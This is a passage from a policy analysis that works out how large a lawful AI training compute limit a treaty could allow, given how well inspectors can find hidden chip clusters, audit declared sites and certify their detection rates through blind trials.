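The entries above 10²⁵ FLOP have no practical effect, since they exceed the budget and the other conditions would apply first. They do show that when lawful progress helps hidden projects only a little, the parties can mostly ignore this condition once detection is decent. When lawful progress helps them a lot, this condition becomes the strictest of the three, and finding clusters of 16 chips instead of 100 raises the limit by a factor of 2.5.

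The first row looks odd because the limit is highest where lawful progress is most dangerous. With detection at 1,000 chips, a hidden project already has too much compute at the starting limit, so the parties have to lower the limit to make the project's task harder. The larger a is, the less they have to lower it. In practice, nobody should rely on this result. The curve is valid only for increases, because even after the parties lower a limit, hidden projects can still use what developers have already published.

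Nobody appears to have measured *a*, but past trends allow a rough guess if compute for leading systems has grown about fourfold a year and the compute needed for a given capability has fallen about threefold a year. If larger runs had caused all of that fall, *a* would be about 0.8. MIRI expects newer data to show a much faster fall, and a tenfold fall each year would make *a* about 1.7.

These guesses are probably too high for a world under a treaty, because developers also find better methods through small experiments that a training limit would not restrict. That progress helps hidden projects whatever the limit is, so it should count toward the estimate of the danger level, not toward a. But a lawful model good enough to do AI research could help a hidden project far more than the trend implies, especially if its developer sells access to it.

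The parties can influence a. Chips don't spread from one developer to another as ideas do, so if lawful developers improve their models mainly by using more compute with known methods, a hidden project learns little that it can use. Publication has the opposite effect. AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a scenario by a group of AI forecasters in which the world delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public so that countries can see what others are doing. This would make restrictions on lawful developers easier to enforce, but a hidden project could read all their findings.

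### Which condition sets the limit

The parties have to satisfy all three conditions, so the limit is the lowest of the three results. The next table combines these results for a declared cluster of 10,000 chips and an exponent of 1, with the other assumptions unchanged. The limits are in units of 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Smallest detectable cluster | Response delay | Hidden training | Overrun | Learning | Limit |
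|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chips | 14 days | None | None | 0.6 | None |
| 100 chips | 14 days | 8.4 | None | 6.4 | None |
| 100 chips | 5 days | 8.4 | 5.7 | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| 16 chips | 5 days | 9.75 | 5.7 | 40 | 5.7 |
| 100 chips | 1 day | 8.4 | 9.1 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| 16 chips | 1 day | 9.75 | 9.1 | 40 | 9.1 |

Getting better at one monitoring task may not raise the limit. If the parties get much better at finding hidden clusters but still need two weeks to respond at a declared site, the limit stays at zero. If they need five days, improving detection from 100 chips to 16 leaves the limit at 5.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A treaty that raised the limit for every certified improvement in detection would set it too high in these cases. To avoid this, the parties would have to recalculate the limit under all three conditions each time and raise it only if the lowest result had risen.

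Taking the lowest result also assumes that a violator breaks the rules in only one way. A government could exceed the limit at a declared site and then move the model to a hidden cluster for further training. To cover that case, the parties would have to subtract both amounts from the budget. With detection at 100 chips and a delay of five days, they could then allow 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 5.7 × 10²⁴. A drafter would do better to use the combined figure for states, which can do both, and perhaps the separate figures for companies.

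### How much depends on the danger level

All of these results assume a danger level of 10²⁶ FLOP, which nobody has established. The next table repeats the calculation for danger levels ten times lower and ten times higher, with the safety factor still at 10. It leaves out the effect of lawful runs on hidden projects, since another unknown would obscure the comparison. The limits are again in units of 10²⁴ FLOP, for a declared cluster of 10,000 chips.

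| Danger level | Detection at 1,000 chips, 14-day delay | Detection at 100 chips, 5-day delay | Detection at 16 chips, 1-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | None | None | 0.14 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | None | 5.7 | 9.1 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 84 | 96 | 99 |

If the danger level is 10²⁷ FLOP, even the weakest monitoring in the table supports a limit nine times higher than the strongest monitoring does when the danger level is 10²⁶. Going from the weakest monitoring to the strongest raises the limit by only 17%. If the danger level is 10²⁵ FLOP, almost no monitoring is good enough. Monitoring makes a big difference only between these two levels, where the compute a violator can get is about as large as the budget.

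If monitoring were far worse than in any of these columns, that range would shift upwards. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that detection starts to fail at around 10,000 chips. A hidden cluster of that size would produce 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 180 days, so the first condition would allow lawful training only if the danger level exceeded 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

Changing the safety factor has the same effect on these two conditions as changing the danger level, because only D/s appears in them. With a danger level of 10²⁶ FLOP, a safety factor of 100 gives the first row of the table and a safety factor of 1 gives the last. A mistake about the danger level leaves much less margin than a comparable mistake about monitoring. Suppose the parties believe the danger level is 10²⁶ FLOP when it is really 10²⁵. With the best monitoring in the table, they would permit runs of 9.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 9% short of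 the true danger level, and a single day's overrun at a declared site would be enough to reach it. If the danger level really is 10²⁶ FLOP, but the parties believe inspectors can find clusters of 100 chips when they can find only clusters of 1,000, a violator could reach 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a quarter of the danger level.

### Where estimates of the danger level come from

The natural starting point is scaling laws, which predict a model's loss, a measure of how badly it guesses the next piece of a text, from the compute used to train it. Companies use them to forecast how well a large model will do from small trial runs. Loss doesn't directly measure whether a model can design a weapon or do research, so someone has to translate it into abilities. MIRI mentions two ways of doing this. One is to estimate how hard it would be to tell the model's output from a human's. The other is to find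 a statistical relation between compute or loss and scores on standard tests, and then show that the tests resemble real work, which is notoriously difficult. Both methods assume that algorithms and data stay the same.

Another approach uses existing models to set a lower bound on the danger level. If developers have trained a model with a given amount of compute and it has not proved dangerous, the danger level for the methods they used must be higher. When MIRI explained its thresholds, it judged that the leading models of the time were not yet dangerous in the sense it cares about. But it also lists reasons to distrust the tests behind such judgments: results may not carry over to real use, and testers may fail to bring out a model's abilities and seldom study how it behaves within larger systems.

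The bound also depends on which danger the parties mean. MIRI notes that AI companies had begun to admit they could not rule out that their models would substantially help novices make biological or chemical weapons. For parties who find that risk unacceptable, AI models may already have passed the danger level, while for those who worry only about superintelligence, models may still be far below it. A single value of D hides this disagreement, and the parties to a treaty would have to settle it before calculating the limit.

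Another weakness is that training compute may matter less in future. Scher and colleagues point to models such as OpenAI's o-series, which gain ability by using more computation to answer each question. If that trend continues, a model trained well below the estimated danger level could become dangerous when its operator runs it on more chips. None of the three conditions covers this, since they concern only training.

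Some people have compared AI training with learning in the human brain. A common rough guess is that the brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, about the same as one H100-equivalent. At that rate, twenty years of learning would take roughly 6 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a hundredth of the danger level assumed above. Nobody knows whether an artificial system could learn as efficiently as a child does, and the guess about the brain could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction. Still, the comparison makes it hard to rule out a danger level far below 10²⁶ FLOP.

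Although official, regulators' thresholds mostly reflect what developers had already built. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sorts possible thresholds by their distance from the frontier, meaning the largest models of the day. It places 10²⁴ FLOP below the frontier, as the most cautious choice, though one that may burden developers unnecessarily. It places 10²⁵ at the frontier, where models may already have dangerous capabilities, and 10²⁶ above it, where new capabilities are difficult to predict. The frontier keeps rising while the amount of compute at which models become dangerous keeps falling, so any match between the two is temporary at best. A commenter on MIRI's post noted that the European Union's threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP and California's is 10²⁶, and suspected that political feasibility had determined both. MIRI replied that it meant to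 contribute the safety analysis.

Al Ramiah and colleagues would have a panel of experts meet regularly to revise the threshold. They concede that this does not explain how the panel would choose a number. The panel would have the same sources as everyone else. Its main advantage may be that it could report how far its members disagree, which the parties need to know to choose a safety factor.

### Choosing the safety factor

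How cautious a safety factor of 10 is depends on how uncertain the estimate of the danger level is. Suppose the panel's best guess is 10²⁶ FLOP and its uncertainty follows a bell curve on a scale of powers of ten. With a standard deviation of one power of ten, the panel would think there is about a two-in-three chance that the danger level lies between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ FLOP. The parties can then calculate the chance that the true danger level is below their budget, and the safety factor that would cut that chance to 1%.

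| Standard deviation (powers of ten) | Chance that the danger level is below the budget if s = 10 | Safety factor for a 1% chance | Resulting budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 15 | 6.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 1 | 16% | 210 | 4.7 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 2 | 31% | 45,000 | 2.2 × 10²¹ FLOP |

With a standard deviation of one, a safety factor of 10 leaves about one chance in six that a run within the budget would be dangerous. That may be acceptable if the harm is a lost export market, but clearly not if it is human extinction, as MIRI fears. Reducing the chance to 1% requires a budget of 4.7 × 10²³ FLOP. A hidden cluster of 16 chips would use about half of that in 180 days, and a declared cluster of 10,000 chips would exceed it in 13 hours. With a standard deviation of two, the budget for a 1% chance is so small that 16 chips would use it up in under two days, so compute limits could not keep the risk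 that low.

The published bans range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Their drafters also weighed enforcement and lost benefits, so the bans are not estimates of the danger level, but given this range, a standard deviation of one power of ten hardly seems too wide. The shape of the curve is also an assumption. If the panel thought a sudden discovery might make very small runs dangerous, the left-hand tail would be fatter and the safety factor would have to be larger. Better monitoring would not reduce the uncertainty or the safety factor, but research that narrowed the uncertainty from one power of ten to half of one would multiply the budget by almost 15.

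A more basic objection to using D this way comes from *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), which argues that training compute is further removed from risk than a model's capabilities are, and that capabilities are already an imperfect guide. It concludes that compute thresholds should not feed directly into high-stakes decisions as criteria for which risks to accept. The calculation above would go against that advice if the parties treated the resulting limit as a safe amount of compute. They can follow the advice by continuing to base the separate ceiling on evidence about the models themselves and applying whichever limit is lower.

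Al Ramiah and colleagues warn against the opposite mistake of making tests of a model's abilities the main threshold. Applying the lower of the two ceilings avoids that too. Suppose inspectors can find clusters of 16 chips and stop an overrun within a day, so that monitoring supports a limit of 9.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If developers have thoroughly tested only models trained with up to 10²⁴ FLOP, and the parties are willing to allow three times that amount, the limit is 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. *Frontier AI Regulation* considers a similar approach, in which a regulator would compare new models with those known to lack dangerous capabilities. The information needed for that comparison may be highly sensitive and difficult to interpret, and it would be even more sensitive between rival governments.

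## What monitoring can police today

No international body inspects AI chips, so nobody has measured how small a hidden cluster inspectors could find or how fast governments could stop a violation. The available evidence is researchers' ratings of monitoring methods and the record of American efforts since 2022 to keep advanced chips out of China through export controls. The RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides verification into showing that declared chips do what their owners claim and showing that nobody is using undeclared ones, both of which depend on knowing how many chips there are.

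### Counting the chips

A register would assign every advanced chip an ID at the factory and track it through sale, use and scrapping. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which rates 20 monitoring and enforcement methods by readiness, classes registers as near-term because they need engineering work but no new research. Fewer than two dozen plants could make advanced chips in 2023, so new chips are easier to record than those already in use. For existing chips, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that owners declare them, inspectors count them on site, and cameras then confirm that they stay there. These inspections could begin at once if governments granted access.

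The size of the existing stock of AI chips is uncertain. Epoch AI's figures imply that the world had roughly 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI cut an earlier total by about a million, or around 5%, after finding that it had not properly subtracted the cloud company Oracle's chips from a residual category (*Changelog*, 2026). A world count accurate to 1% would still leave the equivalent of 200,000 H100s unaccounted for. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of newly sold AI chips doubles about every nine months, so the problem grows every quarter.

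Smuggling gives some idea of how well present tracking works. Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s were smuggled to China through 2025, about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's. The estimate starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege that nearly 300,000 went missing or left their declared route. Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of these. The researchers then guessed that 25% of diversion comes to light, with a range from 10% to 80%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. As a check, they multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by the volume each might handle, which gave a median of 700,000, compared with 530,000 from the first method.

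CNAS, a Washington think tank, had earlier found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese online marketplaces (CNAS, 2025). The sellers' statements implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2024, though CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended CNAS's estimate to cover 2025. The table shows these estimates in H100-equivalents, using Epoch AI's conversions.

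| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The agreement between them is weaker support than it looks, because ChinaTalk began with CNAS's figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of CNAS's method.

In November 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis gave a much higher figure, putting the restricted Nvidia hardware in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* converted that into 1.5 million B200 chips or 2.1 million older H200s. Epoch AI counts a B200 as about 2.5 H100s, so that power could represent 2.1 to 3.8 million H100-equivalents, which is more than Epoch AI's estimate of all the AI compute in China at the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis did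 not explain its conversion, and if its figure includes cooling and other equipment, the number of chips is lower. The SemiAnalysis figure may also include chips that arrived in 2026.

In October 2026 the Israeli security firm Lava identified 32 banned chips on the network of China Telecom, a state-owned company, but could not say where they physically were. In Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, an Nvidia spokesperson played down smuggling, citing court cases to put diversion at less than half of one percent. Out of 20 million chips, that could still be almost 100,000.

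Public records show only a small part of the trade in restricted chips. The American nonprofit C4ADS searched them and found about $13.4 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips that had travelled through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. In a single criminal case, prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth of servers went to China. Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* distinguishes that figure from the $2.5 billion that the intermediary in the case allegedly spent on servers.

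Records are more useful when two parties have counted the same goods. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Press reports say that the cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but that Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Neither gap proves smuggling, but an inspector could use both to decide where to look first.

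Chips could also report their own location. A server sends a chip a coded question that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply that takes one millisecond shows that the chip is within about 150 kilometres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run over several years. The method works only if each chip's secret key stays safe, and today's chips may not protect it from a determined government. Nvidia has said it is developing a location tool, but had not released it by October 2026.

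A chip's location does not show who is using it, however. An investor explains in The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026) that American rules allow Chinese companies to rent Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres because the rules restrict where a chip goes, not who uses it. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the controls to remote use. Inspectors under an AI treaty would face the same problem, because they would have to know whose training run each declared chip was working on.

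A treaty might still account for smuggled chips. Many of them probably do ordinary commercial work, and the Chinese government could declare them if it joined. But chips sold legally elsewhere are on no international register either, so estimates of smuggling are a better guide to the quality of present records than to how many chips a future violator would have.

### Finding undeclared sites

Satellites and power meters can reveal large data centres. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford University report, Harack, Trager and colleagues expect such methods to show the broad outline of another state's investment in computing and power. The RAND paper treats satellite images as a less robust supplement to its main methods. Power data alone can't distinguish AI training from weather simulation or other heavy computing, and according to *Hardware-Level Governance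 of AI Compute*, no published study has measured how often power-based detection would raise a false alarm.

Small clusters use little power. Training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, used about 150 kilowatts on average. At the H200's rating of 700 watts, 10,000 H100-equivalents need 7 megawatts, not counting cooling. The newer B200 uses 1,000 watts for about 2.5 times the computing speed, so the same capacity needs 4 megawatts. As chips become more efficient, a cluster of a given capacity becomes harder to notice. Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate that detection starts to fail at around 10,000 chips is therefore likely to become outdated, even if it is correct today.

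Three of the six methods in the RAND paper rely on people instead of instruments. Whistleblowers may report a violation, inspectors may interview staff, and intelligence agencies may recruit sources or intercept messages. RAND's researchers consider these methods the closest to ready, because they need no new technology and governments have used all of them before, but they call the effectiveness of each one unclear. Whistleblowing, for example, depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. A hidden project with 10,000 chips presumably needs more staff than one with 1,000, so the chance of a report should rise with size. Nobody has published a curve that relates the two, so governments can't use these methods to set a number for the smallest detectable cluster.

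### One hidden cluster or all the hidden chips

The calculation of hidden compute assumed that the violator had a single cluster just below the smallest detectable size. A state might instead combine several such clusters, and its hidden compute would then depend on its total stock of undeclared chips. If 100,000 untracked chips worked together for 180 days, they would perform 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times as much as a cluster of the size Koopmanschap and Barten estimated. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled chips would perform about 10²⁸ FLOP in the same period.

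To train one model together, scattered chips would have to exchange data constantly, which is much slower between distant buildings than within one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that start-ups have still trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) across continents at ordinary internet speeds, though such models are small by current standards. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that training across many sites will lose very little efficiency. The chips would also have to be under one organisation's control. Smuggled chips belong to many buyers, and a government that requisitioned them would have to let many more people in on the secret.

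More sites also give inspectors more chances. If each site had a 30% chance of discovery within 180 days, independently of the others, inspectors would find at least one of ten sites about 97% of the time. The chances might not be independent, since a government good at hiding one site is probably good at hiding the next. Finding one site also might not end the project. A sensible drafter would therefore treat the smallest detectable cluster as a low estimate of what a state could use, and the total stock of untracked chips as a high one.

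### Checking what declared chips do

The other three methods in the RAND paper observe declared chips directly. Security features inside a chip can keep a log of its work. A network tap, a device attached to the cables between chips, can compare the data passing through with the job the operator declared. Sensors can record physical quantities such as power consumption, which inspectors use to estimate how much computation took place. In this method, the developer also saves intermediate copies of its model, and inspectors repeat selected parts of the training to see whether they get the same result.

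Inspectors can then do what *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls compute accounting, which means adding up the chip time that the verified jobs used and checking whether enough is left over for a violation. In 180 days, a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents has 18 million chip-days, and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs only 116,000 of them, or 0.6%. To rule out a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold for the ban in the MIRI draft, inspectors would have to account for all but 0.06% of the chip-days.

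Current tools are much less precise. Software that recognises AI training from power use, network traffic and similar signals has reached 95% accuracy, but only in settings where nobody was trying to mislead it. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist are more hopeful about detecting jobs split into pieces that each stay under a threshold, but their method depends on assumptions about what cloud companies can observe. A check on declared totals is available now. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) suggest calculating a run's compute from the hardware and again from the size of the model, then comparing the results. A large discrepancy would justify further questions, but the check can't reveal a run that nobody declared.

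Repeating part of a training run also requires a data centre that both governments trust, or one side would have to hand over its models and data. Harack and colleagues' scheme includes such a centre, plus special verification hardware in ordinary data centres. They judge that rules on data-centre computation would be unverifiable if introduced today, but verifiable after about five years of serious effort. RAND's researchers similarly say operators could probably get round the chip-based and device-based methods until research advances substantially. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, co-wrote both assessments, so they are not fully independent.

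Estimates vary by device. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that engineers could design and test one type of secure add-on processor in under two years, then fit it to existing chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites 18 months to four years to develop counters that measure a chip's total FLOP, and four more years before enough chips contain them. On those figures, a counter programme that started at the end of 2026 would finish between 2032 and 2034. In August 2026 Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, still listed verification technology among the things governments needed to speed up. They thought their preferred way of slowing AI development would be impossible without such preparation.

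### Auditing how companies use their compute

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, November 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how they divide their compute between research, safety work and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. Because the proposal relies on auditors and company records, it would not have to wait for new chips. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, intends it as a first step towards "pacing", by which he means delaying the date at which AI systems reach a given level of capability.

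Lifland argues that almost any restriction short of switching off the chips needs these audits, because a company could do the forbidden work on unmonitored compute. Auditors would have to establish that the compute they can see is used as declared, and that there is no other compute. He also gives a reason to look beyond the size of training runs. If a limit delays large runs but research on methods continues, unused improvements accumulate, and capabilities could jump when a larger run is allowed. That would be a problem for a limit designed to rise. He says he has medium confidence in these arguments.

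*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) explains how an audit would work. The company first logs every job on its chips, recording the chip time, chip type, who started the job and, depending on the kind of work, the model or data involved. It then converts the chip time into a common unit and uses AI tools and human reviewers to classify each job by whether it could improve AI capabilities. Work that improves both capabilities and safety counts as capabilities research. The company also estimates how much of its compute was idle.

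Next, the company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with its method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. In one of Dean and Larsen's invented examples, 64% of compute goes to capabilities research, 19% to customers and 7% is idle, with the rest in smaller categories. The report also describes a random sample of around 30 projects that the company classified as having no effect on capabilities, with larger projects more likely to appear. If the company had misclassified a tenth of the compute in that category, 30 independent draws would include at least one misclassified project about 96% of the time, but a reader would still have to recognise it from the description. Finally, an outside auditor verifies the report. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish it where false statements carry legal penalties, such as in their financial accounts.

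Dean and Larsen argue that an actual slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat, and that this basic version is not robust enough to withstand that pressure. They worry most about companies using compute outside the audit and misclassifying capabilities research, partly because both can happen without anyone deliberately lying. They argue that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even under significant adversarial pressure. That figure comes from an argument about a proposed system, and nobody has yet observed it in practice.

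An error of 6% could be acceptable for a rule on how a company divides its compute. If the rule capped capabilities research at 20%, the true share might be 26%, still far below the 64% in the example. The same error is much less acceptable for a limit on single training runs. If the error is a share of all the company's compute, and the company has 660,000 H100-equivalents, about as many as xAI had at the end of 2025, then 6% is about 40,000 chips. Those chips could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in three days and 6 × 10²⁶ in 180 days. The idle time in the example is even larger.

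Audits would be better at catching very large runs than smaller ones. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that inspectors start with the jobs that use the most compute and check whether they are capabilities research. On a site with 100,000 chips, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy every chip for nearly twelve days, and an auditor with access to the logs should notice it. The same site could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours.

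### How long detection takes

Export-control cases suggest that outsiders may need much longer than 180 days. In the case involving $510 million of allegedly diverted servers, the shipments took place in April and May 2025, and prosecutors announced charges ten months later, in March 2026. Another defendant, accused of sending servers to China in 2023 and 2024, was arrested only in October 2026. Charges come later than detection, though, and Epoch AI notes that American officials had stopped shipments to the intermediary in the first case long before the indictment.

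Existing checks on buyers have not been reliable either. Prosecutors in the same case allege that the defendants deceived auditors about where the servers were. Investigators in Taiwan discovered a separate 130-server scheme during an inquiry into drug smuggling. A treaty inspectorate with a right of access should do better than customs officers and prosecutors. But if a hidden project ran for 300 days instead of 180, its compute would be two-thirds larger than in the calculations here.

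At declared sites, the delay in detecting a violation depends on how often someone checks. If companies report every two weeks, a violation could continue for 14 days before the company had to disclose it, and the audit and the governments' response would take more time. A cluster of 10,000 chips can perform 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 14 days. Continuous measurement would shorten the delay, but the devices that could provide it in a form rival governments trust still need years of development.

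### The limit these figures support

Under the best current estimates, with the earlier danger level of 10²⁶ FLOP and safety factor of 10, none of the three conditions supports a limit. A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would use 16 times the budget in 180 days, and a declared cluster of that size would exceed the budget during a 14-day response. The formula for what hidden projects learn from lawful runs gives a result below the starting point of its curve, so the parties cannot use it.

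A higher danger level changes the answer only if the hidden project stays small. The table applies the condition for hidden training, still with a safety factor of 10 and a 180-day project.

| Danger level | Hidden project of 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 660,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | None | None | None |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | None | None | None |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 8.4 × 10²⁶ | None | None |
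| 10²⁹ FLOP | 9.8 × 10²⁷ | 8.4 × 10²⁷ | None |

The entry for a danger level of 10²⁸ FLOP and 10,000 hidden chips is close to the 10²⁷ FLOP ban in the plans by Aguirre and by Miotti and colleagues. To rely on this entry, the parties would have to believe that no run below 10²⁸ FLOP is dangerous and that no state could combine several hidden clusters. They would also have to keep declared clusters small. A site with 100,000 chips could overrun by 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in two weeks, which fits within the budget of 10²⁷, but a site with a million chips could exceed the whole budget in that time.

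Even with a result of "none," the parties need not ban all training. If a hidden cluster can already perform 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a lawful limit of 10²⁴ raises the total available to a violator by less than 1%, so forbidding those small runs would barely reduce the danger from cheating. The result means that monitoring gives no grounds for a higher limit. The parties would have to choose a starting limit for other reasons, as MIRI did, and spend their effort on reducing hidden compute.

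How much inspectors need to improve depends on the danger level. At 10²⁷ FLOP, the condition for hidden training starts to allow lawful runs once inspectors can find clusters of about 6,400 chips, which is not far from Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate. At 10²⁶ FLOP, inspectors would have to find clusters of about 640 chips and respond at a declared site of 10,000 chips within eleven days.

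## Certifying that monitoring has improved

If the danger level is 10²⁶ FLOP and the safety factor is 10, the budget for any one model is 10²⁵ FLOP. Monitoring is then good enough to allow lawful runs only once inspectors can find hidden clusters of about 640 chips within 180 days. An inspectorate that claimed it could do this would need to prove it, and the parties would need to know exactly what the proof covered. Nuclear inspectors have dealt with both problems since the 1970s.

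### What a certificate should contain

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. In 1977 an advisory group proposed numbers for how much material must be missing to matter, how soon inspectors should notice, how likely they should be to notice, and how often they may raise a false alarm. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the group offered these numbers as provisional planning guidelines, not requirements.

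The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of nuclear material at which nobody can rule out that a state could make a bomb. It is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of uranium-235. The IAEA estimates that making material usable in a weapon would take 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium in spent reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. It uses these estimates to help decide how often to inspect. Inspectors look both for gradual losses that add up to a significant quantity and for the sudden removal of that much.

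For AI training, the equivalent of the significant quantity is the budget for one model, which in the running example is 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 116,000 chip-days. If the training limit is 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a violator who starts from a lawful model can use another 58,000 chip-days before exceeding the budget. The larger the project, the less time there is to find and stop it.

| Hidden cluster (H100-equivalents) | Time until the model exceeds the budget |
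|---|---|
| 100 | 19 months |
| 1,000 | 58 days |
| 10,000 | 6 days |
| 100,000 | 14 hours |

Certifying that inspectors find any cluster of 100 or more chips within 180 days would therefore not support this limit, because a cluster of 1,000 chips could finish in 60 days. Besides the size of the smallest detectable cluster, the parties need to know how much faster inspectors find larger ones. The IAEA similarly expects faster detection for material closer to a bomb.

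An invented certificate for this limit might contain the following entries.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Violation | An undeclared site running 100 or more H100-equivalents |
| Delay | Found within 180 days at 100 chips, 40 days at 1,000 and 3 days at 10,000 |
| Probability | At least 90% at each size, with 95% confidence |
| False alarms | No more than 10 a year in each country |
| Territory | All territory of the parties, except for listed sites |
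| Expiry | 12 months after the last test |

The delays leave governments some time to act, though only about three days at 10,000 chips. The false-alarm rate matters because hidden clusters are rare. If inspectors screen 2,000 suspicious buildings a year and one contains a cluster, a method that wrongly flags 1% of the others will raise about 20 false alarms. Even if the method detects 95% of real clusters, only about one alarm in 22 will be genuine. A government is unlikely to shut down a site within three days on such weak evidence, and 20 unnecessary inspections a year is more than the Soviet Union would accept in the test-ban talks.

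The territory entry prevents the parties from applying a result to places where nobody tested it. A certificate for the United States and China would not cover chips that either country rents elsewhere. The list of excluded sites would show how much of each country inspectors cannot enter.

A certificate that AI monitoring has improved needs an expiry date, because better algorithms keep making small clusters more dangerous. Erben and colleagues recommend regular reviews of compute thresholds for the same reason, and a certificate should expire at least as often as those reviews take place. The IAEA's quantities do not need an expiry date, because 8 kg of plutonium is as dangerous this year as it was last year.

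The IAEA also relaxes some inspections on the basis of a formal finding. If a state grants it wider access, the agency can draw a "broader conclusion" that all the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, and may then inspect some facilities less. According to Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament website, 69 states without nuclear weapons were under this lighter regime at the end of 2021. The conclusion rests on inspectors finding no signs of diversion or undeclared activity, so its value depends on how likely they were to find any that existed. Suppose the parties to an AI agreement think there is a 10% chance that a state has a hidden computing cluster. If inspectors with a 95% chance of detecting it find nothing, the probability falls to about 0.5%. If they had only a 30% chance of detecting it, the probability falls to 7%. A certificate should therefore state how likely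 inspectors were to detect a violation, as well as what they found.

### Blind trials

The most direct way to measure detection is to stage violations. Testers set up undeclared clusters without telling the monitoring staff, then count how many the staff find in time. The chips can do harmless work, as long as the site resembles a real violation from the outside.

If inspectors detect fewer than 95% of such clusters, they have less than a 5% chance of finding 59 in a row. Finding 59 in a row therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that they detect at least 95%. If they miss one, they need 93 trials in total to support the same conclusion.

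| Detection probability to demonstrate | Trials needed with no miss | Trials needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

Good inspectors can easily fail such a test. If they detect 99% of clusters, they still have a 45% chance of missing at least one in 59. Allowing one miss in 93 trials lowers their chance of failure to 24%. The parties have to choose the number of trials in advance, because inspectors who may start again after each failure will eventually pass by luck. With a true detection rate of exactly 95%, they would have a 22% chance of passing at least one of five attempts at the 59-trial test.

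To measure false alarms, testers also need sites that look suspicious but contain nothing illegal. Inspectors must check 299 of these innocent sites without a false alarm to show, with 95% confidence, that they wrongly flag fewer than 1% of them.

If each trial lasts up to 180 days and testers can run ten at once, 59 trials would take about three years. If the compute needed for a dangerous model keeps falling threefold a year, it would have fallen 27-fold by then, so testers would be certifying that inspectors can find clusters of 100 chips when they need to find clusters of four. Testers could run all 59 trials at once, but at the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 chips, that would tie up hardware worth about $180 million. The parties might settle for a 90% standard, which would require only 29 trials and take half as long.

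A cheaper preliminary test would use the register of declared clusters. Analysts would try to locate declared sites from satellite images and power data without seeing the register, and the parties could run hundreds of these trials. If analysts cannot find a cluster that nobody is hiding, they will not find a hidden one of the same size. Success would prove much less, because analysts who find declared clusters could still miss hidden ones.

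### What trials cannot measure

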